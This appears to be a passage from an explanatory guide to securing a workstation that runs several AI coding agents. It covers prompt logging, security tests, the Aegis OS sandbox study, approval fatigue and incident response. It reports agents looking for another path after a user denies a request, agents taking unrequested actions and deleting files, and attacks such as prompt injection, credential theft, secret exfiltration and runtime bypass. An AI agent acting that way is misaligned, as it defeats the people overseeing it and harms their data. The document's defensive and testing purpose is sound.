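To find out why an agent acted, an investigator usually needs the prompt. The harness sends the model whatever the agent has read along with the user's request, so a full record of Agent C's prompts duplicates much of Dana's mailbox. If Agent A works with customer records, its prompts contain those too. Dana has kept the customer data file away from her agents, but careless logging could put the same records in a less protected place.

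Prompts can also reveal more than a list of actions. Flanagan compares a record of visits to airline websites with an instruction to find a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets the traveler to a job interview without their employer finding out. If Dana's company can read her prompts, it can learn things she would never have put in a work message. Shared identifiers add to the risk because services could use them to combine what each knows about her.

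AgentSight and AgentLoupe both capture the text of prompts and pass their traces to another AI model for analysis. If that model runs on a vendor's servers, the private text goes to one more company. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed logs can conflict with privacy rules that require organizations to collect no more data than they need. They suggest redaction and selective recording, but haven't established which methods keep enough detail for an audit.

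Dana can keep two logs. The permanent one would hold the fields from the improved record for `q3.csv`, with a request number in place of the prompt. The other would hold the encrypted prompts for perhaps 30 days, and she and the company would agree in advance on who may open it and when. The permanent log can include a fingerprint of each prompt so that she can later show that nobody altered the text. She should calculate it with a secret key, because otherwise someone could guess a short prompt and check the guess against the fingerprint.

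Thirty days is a compromise. If Dana discovers in March that an agent damaged a file in December, she can still identify the session and who started it, but she may no longer be able to find out what that person asked for.

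## Testing the whole arrangement

Dana now has separate accounts, a credential broker, a merging account, a dispatcher and a set of logs. A mistake in any of their settings could leave a gap that she doesn't notice until an agent finds it. Existing benchmarks won't help her much. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) points out that most of them measure whether an agent completes its task, not whether it stayed within its authority or whether the host can reconstruct what it did.

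### A test for each promise

| Promise | Test | Result that counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| No agent can read the customer data file | Put a decoy with invented records beside it, and try to open the decoy from each agent's account with a file tool, a shell command and a script | Every attempt fails and appears in the log |
| A canceled token stops working | Keep a copy of a test token, cancel the token, and use the copy to request the server's status | The service refuses the copy within a time Dana has chosen |
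| Simultaneous edits survive | Have Agents A and B change different lines of one file, then the same line | Both changes survive the first time, and the merge reports a conflict the second time |
| A loop stops at its limit | Replace the agents with a small program that answers every comment | The chain ends after its permitted number of runs, even if the comments lack a chain identifier |
| Dana can trace an action | Run a session in which she knows every action, and pick 20 at random | Each leads back to a process, a session, a request and a person |

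The last test gives her an estimate of Attribution Completeness based on just 20 actions. At least one of them should come from a scheduled job, since those actions are the hardest to trace.

If Dana asks Agent C to open the decoy and it declines, that doesn't count as a pass, because she still doesn't know whether the host would have blocked the attempt. She should run the commands herself under each agent's account, with no model involved, and then let the real agents try. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are built to look for another path after a user denies a request.

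A test can also pass because something is broken. When Zhao first tested Aegis OS on Linux, two groups of attacks failed only because a mistake in the sandbox had hidden the agents' working folders. Zhao fixed the mistake and reported it. Dana can guard against such false passes by pairing each forbidden action with a permitted one. For example, Agent A's account should fail to open the decoy, then succeed in opening the source code.

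Dana also needs to test ordinary work, because a host that blocks everything would pass every security test. Agent A could fix a known bug and install a package, Agent B could add a small feature, and Agent C could draft a reply to a customer. Dana should record how many of these jobs succeed and how often the agents have to ask her for something. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, reports blocked actions and completed work separately, because a system can block more actions simply by obstructing legitimate work.

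### Repeating the tests after an update

An update can stop some rules in a settings file from applying, even if the file itself hasn't changed. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on several plans began in August 2026 to use a mode in which an AI classifier, not the user, reviews each action. In that mode, Claude Code sets aside any "allow" rule broad enough to let arbitrary code run.

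Updates already require the administrator account, so Dana can run the tests on the new version in a virtual machine before updating her workstation. She should also run the tests on a schedule, since a vendor can change the model without a software update.

Dana's own changes matter as much as the vendors'. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) advises organizations to watch for settings that drift from an approved baseline and protections that have failed. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026), which examines agent incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, adds that containment has to hold when a configuration accidentally opens a route and when several runs exchange information. If Dana adds a shared folder, she should therefore work out again which data can reach the internet.

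### Aegis OS

Zhao's preprint, dated October 2026, describes Aegis OS, which comes closest to testing such an arrangement as a whole. Aegis OS runs Google Antigravity, Claude Code and Codex under one runtime, a program outside the agents' sandboxes that gives them tools for editing files and running commands.

When an agent starts a job, the runtime gives it a private copy of the project. The copy shares its data on disk with the original until the agent changes something, so copying a project of 1,000 files took only 6.3 milliseconds on a Mac and 15.6 on one Linux filesystem. The agent edits, builds and tests there without asking anyone. It can also take snapshots and return to them. Returning to a snapshot restored 200 damaged files in under 9 milliseconds. The operating system's sandbox keeps the agent's commands from writing to the real project and lets them reach the network only through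 a proxy.

The agent never receives a real token, only a placeholder. The proxy acts as a credential broker, replacing the placeholder with the token only when the request goes to the right service, uses a permitted operation and has a permitted address. It also searches outgoing requests for known secrets and for text that looks like a key.

When the agent has finished, it asks to commit its changes to the real project. The runtime does a three-way merge with anything other agents have committed, can run a check such as compiling the result, and prompts the user for approval. The user can instead grant a lease, for example for an hour, during which commits need no approval unless they change build scripts, commit hooks or other files that run automatically.

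Zhao counted how often different approval rules would interrupt the user:

| Approval rule | Prompts in 1,500 controlled calls | Prompts in 28,087 calls from real sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before every change | 860 (57.33%) | 14,974 (53.31%) |
| Ask, but pre-approve some actions | 680 (45.33%) | 8,016 (28.54%) |
| Private copies, with approval at each commit | 50 (3.33%) | 1,397 (4.97%) |
| Private copies, with leases | 1 (0.07%) | 315 (1.12%) |

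The controlled calls came from 50 scripted jobs, each with 30 steps and one commit, so the 50 prompts follow directly from the design. The real calls are more informative. Over the 52 sessions, the average falls from 288 prompts per session to about six. But Zhao got these figures by applying each rule to existing logs from a single organization, and the agents might have worked differently under Aegis OS. In five other sessions, agents used Aegis OS to work on its own code, and 1.72% of their calls needed a prompt.

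Private copies account for most of the reduction in prompts. Leases remove another 1,082, but partly by letting changes into the project that nobody has looked at.

Zhao then ran 80 attacks, ten in each of eight categories, and compared Aegis OS with an unprotected computer and with a sandbox modeled on those in vendors' tools.

| Category | Succeeded with no protection | Succeeded with a vendor-style sandbox and network access | Succeeded with Aegis OS |
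|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering with files | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Reading stored credentials | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Sending secrets to unapproved sites | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Reaching another organization's data | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Planting files that run automatically | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Misusing a secret at an approved site | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Leaving a conflicting commit half-finished | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Overwriting another agent's edit | 10 | 10 | 0 |
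| Total | 80 | 68 | 0 |

The counts were the same on macOS and Linux. The unprotected computer failed every time because Zhao wrote the attacks to succeed there. The comparison with the vendor-style sandbox is also less fair than it looks, because the file-tampering attacks in it damaged the project itself. Those in the main test wrote outside the project, which such a sandbox is built to stop. Another 30 of the sandbox's 68 failures are in categories it doesn't try to prevent, such as half-finished commits. With the network switched off, 48 attacks still succeeded, and agents couldn't download packages.

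Zhao also switched off one component at a time. In seven of the eight cases, all ten attacks in at least one category then succeeded. When the rule that separates organizations was off, only five succeeded, because the file store had its own check. Each component therefore blocks some attacks, but Zhao acknowledges that this pattern is partly by design, since each category was written to test one component.

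The tests of simultaneous work went equally well. Three agents edited different parts of one program, and all three changes survived, whereas only one survived when they wrote to a shared file. In ten trials, two agents changed the same line, and the runtime refused the second commit every time. In ten more, one agent renamed a function while another added a call to the old name, and the compiler caught the error every time. The last result depends on someone supplying a suitable check, since a compiler wouldn't catch the mistake with euros and cents.

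### Where the guarantees stop

Aegis OS protects only what goes through it, so its guarantees depend on disabling or rerouting each harness's built-in tools. For Antigravity, Zhao describes a hook that blocks the built-in tools and directs the agent to the runtime's versions. For Claude Code and Codex, Zhao describes connecting the runtime and pre-approving some of its tools. If an update renames a tool or causes the hook to be skipped, an agent could write to the real project again, and the runtime might have no record of it.

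Dana can reduce this dependence by running each harness under an account that has no write access to the real project. The kernel's file permissions would then block writes to the project from a built-in tool that escapes the runtime. She can test this by turning the hook off and checking that the write still fails.

The credential results are stronger for Linux than for macOS, because the Linux sandbox hides the whole home folder and then restores the parts that programming tools need, while the macOS sandbox blocks a list of known places. One of the ten attacks tried a folder meant to represent a place the designer hadn't foreseen, but Zhao's printed macOS rules include that folder by name. A token in an unlisted folder could still be readable.

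Zhao describes other gaps. An agent allowed to post to a service could include confidential source code in the post, and a filter that looks for keys wouldn't catch it. Harmful code could also pass through a commit and do damage later, when someone runs the program outside the sandbox.

### What zero successes in 80 attacks can prove

Suppose the 80 attacks were independent of one another and a random sample of those Dana will face. If each had a probability p of succeeding, the chance of seeing no successes would be (1 − p)⁸⁰. The highest p that would still produce this result 5% of the time is:

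p = 1 − 0.05^(1/80) ≈ 0.037

The result would therefore rule out a success rate above about 3.7%, with 95% confidence. That isn't very reassuring, because an attacker with a 3.7% chance of success on each of 100 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 98% of the time.

The attacks weren't independent, though. The ten attempts to write outside the project all met the same kernel rule, so if the first failed, the others probably would too. If each of the eight categories counts as a single observation, the bound rises to 31%.

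The attacks a designer chooses for testing aren't a random sample of the attacks the system will face. An adaptive attacker studies the defense, learns from each refusal and looks for whatever the designer left out. Once an attack works, the attacker can repeat it with a success rate close to 100%, however rare such attacks are among all possible ones. No number of failed test attacks can put an upper limit on that success rate. Anderson's panel made much the same objection to break-in exercises in 1972.

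The results of testing Claude Code's auto mode depended heavily on who chose the attacks. In a prompt-injection test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts succeeded. But when Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, auto mode's classifier missed 12% of them, and it still missed 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. The two tests measured different things, but someone who read only about the first might have concluded that no attack works.

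Outside testers are therefore worth having. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that US agencies recommended outside testing in October for developers of the most advanced models. No outsider seems to have published a test of Aegis OS yet. Dana probably can't hire a security firm for one workstation, but she can ask Omar, who didn't write the rules, to try to get around them.

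### Approval fatigue

Several of Dana's controls rely on a person to approve requests, so she has to test that person as well. The main risk is approval fatigue, the habit of approving requests without reading them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats attention as a limited resource. A reviewer who gets five requests a day can read each one, but a harmful request among 500 is likely to be approved.

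The best figures come from Anthropic, which hired 1,053 professional testers who knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

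Anthropic published this to justify replacing the prompts. The testers also had less to lose than Dana does, because they weren't working on their own code. The decline fits approval fatigue, but fatigue can't explain all the misses, because about 83% of the testers missed the command even when they had seen few prompts.

Part of the problem is that prompts often don't show what the user needs to judge an action. Of the 105 reports that Zhong and colleagues traced partly to the user's review, 80 involved automatic approval and 31 involved an uninformative prompt, such as one that named a script but not what it would do. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the action itself may not contain this information. When Dana approves version 214, its safety may depend on a change that Agent B made last week after reading a poisoned web page.

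People also review some things more carefully than others. In the survey for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code often approved at least one type of action without close review. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of requests for single actions. That may be because plans are easier to judge, or because most single actions are harmless.

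This partly supports Zhao's idea of asking once, about a finished change, but fewer prompts don't guarantee better decisions. Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones, and 94.1% of the required work got done.

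Another group first set general rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules. They saw fewer prompts than the group that reviewed each action individually (10.9 on average, compared with 18), but approved more of the unrequested actions they were asked about (66.8%, compared with 40.3%). The comparison isn't exact, because each person's rules determined which actions they saw. Some participants may also have found the unrequested actions helpful.

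Zhao measured how many prompts Aegis OS removes, but not whether people catch more mistakes in the prompts that remain. The estimate of time saved assumes each approval takes five seconds, which might be enough for one command but not for a change that took the agent 29 steps. Reviewing finished code can also become a habit. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) found signs of this in reviewers' behavior when they checked AI-written code, though not in the wording of their comments.

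Dana can test how carefully she reviews changes by asking Omar to slip an obviously wrong but harmless one into her queue now and then. If she approves three out of ten of these, she should reduce the number of requests, make them clearer, or stop counting her approval as protection. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that approval prompts should show whether an action can be undone, which would help her decide which requests need more of her time.

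Without any approval prompts, safety depends more on the sandbox. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that automatic approval inside a sandbox works only if someone has configured the sandbox correctly. People may still supervise their agents without prompts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt their agents more often.

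### When a test or an agent fails

A failed test is usually less urgent than a real incident. If Agent B can open the decoy after an update, Dana should suspend the agent, restore the previous version, and search the log for any access to the real customer data file since the update, which would be a real incident.

She may have too little time to read a manual, so the response has to be ready beforehand, preferably as a script that the administrator account can run. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, and TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports a developer's allegation against Claude Code.

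Published advice differs on where to begin. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, starts by revoking credentials and blocking outgoing traffic. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), written mainly for AI developers, lists collecting evidence ahead of shutting the agent down. Dana can avoid most of this conflict by pausing the agent, which stops it without erasing what it holds in memory. I would use this order on her workstation:

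1. Stop the process. Block new starts in the dispatcher, then pause everything that runs under the agent's account, or the whole virtual machine if it is Agent C.
2. Revoke credentials. Cancel every token the agent could have read, not just those that appear in the log, because a copy may already be on another computer. Remove the agent from the broker's rules too.
3. Preserve the evidence. Make the shared repository read-only, and copy the logs, transcripts, settings, instruction files and the agent's saved memory to a place that no agent can reach. The paused processes can end after that.
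4. Restore the files from a backup made before the incident. The agents' accounts must never have had access to it, and Dana should have practiced restoring from it.
5. Check the other agents. Use the graph of permissions to find everything they could have received from the failed one, including notes, scheduled jobs and copied tokens.

Recovering the agents' memory is easy to skip once the files are restored. Restarting Agent C, for example, won't remove injected text that Agent A has already saved in its notes. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recommends rebuilding an agent's memory from records of known origin, because a backup of the whole memory may contain the same injected text.

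Recovering quickly can still conflict with preserving evidence. NIST tells organizations to balance quick recovery against a more thorough investigation. If customer records are leaving the machine, Dana should disconnect the network immediately, even if she may lose some evidence. If an agent has only damaged its own copy of the code, she can take a day to find out why.

NIST, NSA and CISA advise verifying containment before any agent resumes work. Dana should rerun all her tests, including those that check whether the agents can still do ordinary work, since a hurried repair often blocks too much. She should also turn the incident into a new test and run it against all three agents, even if only one failed.
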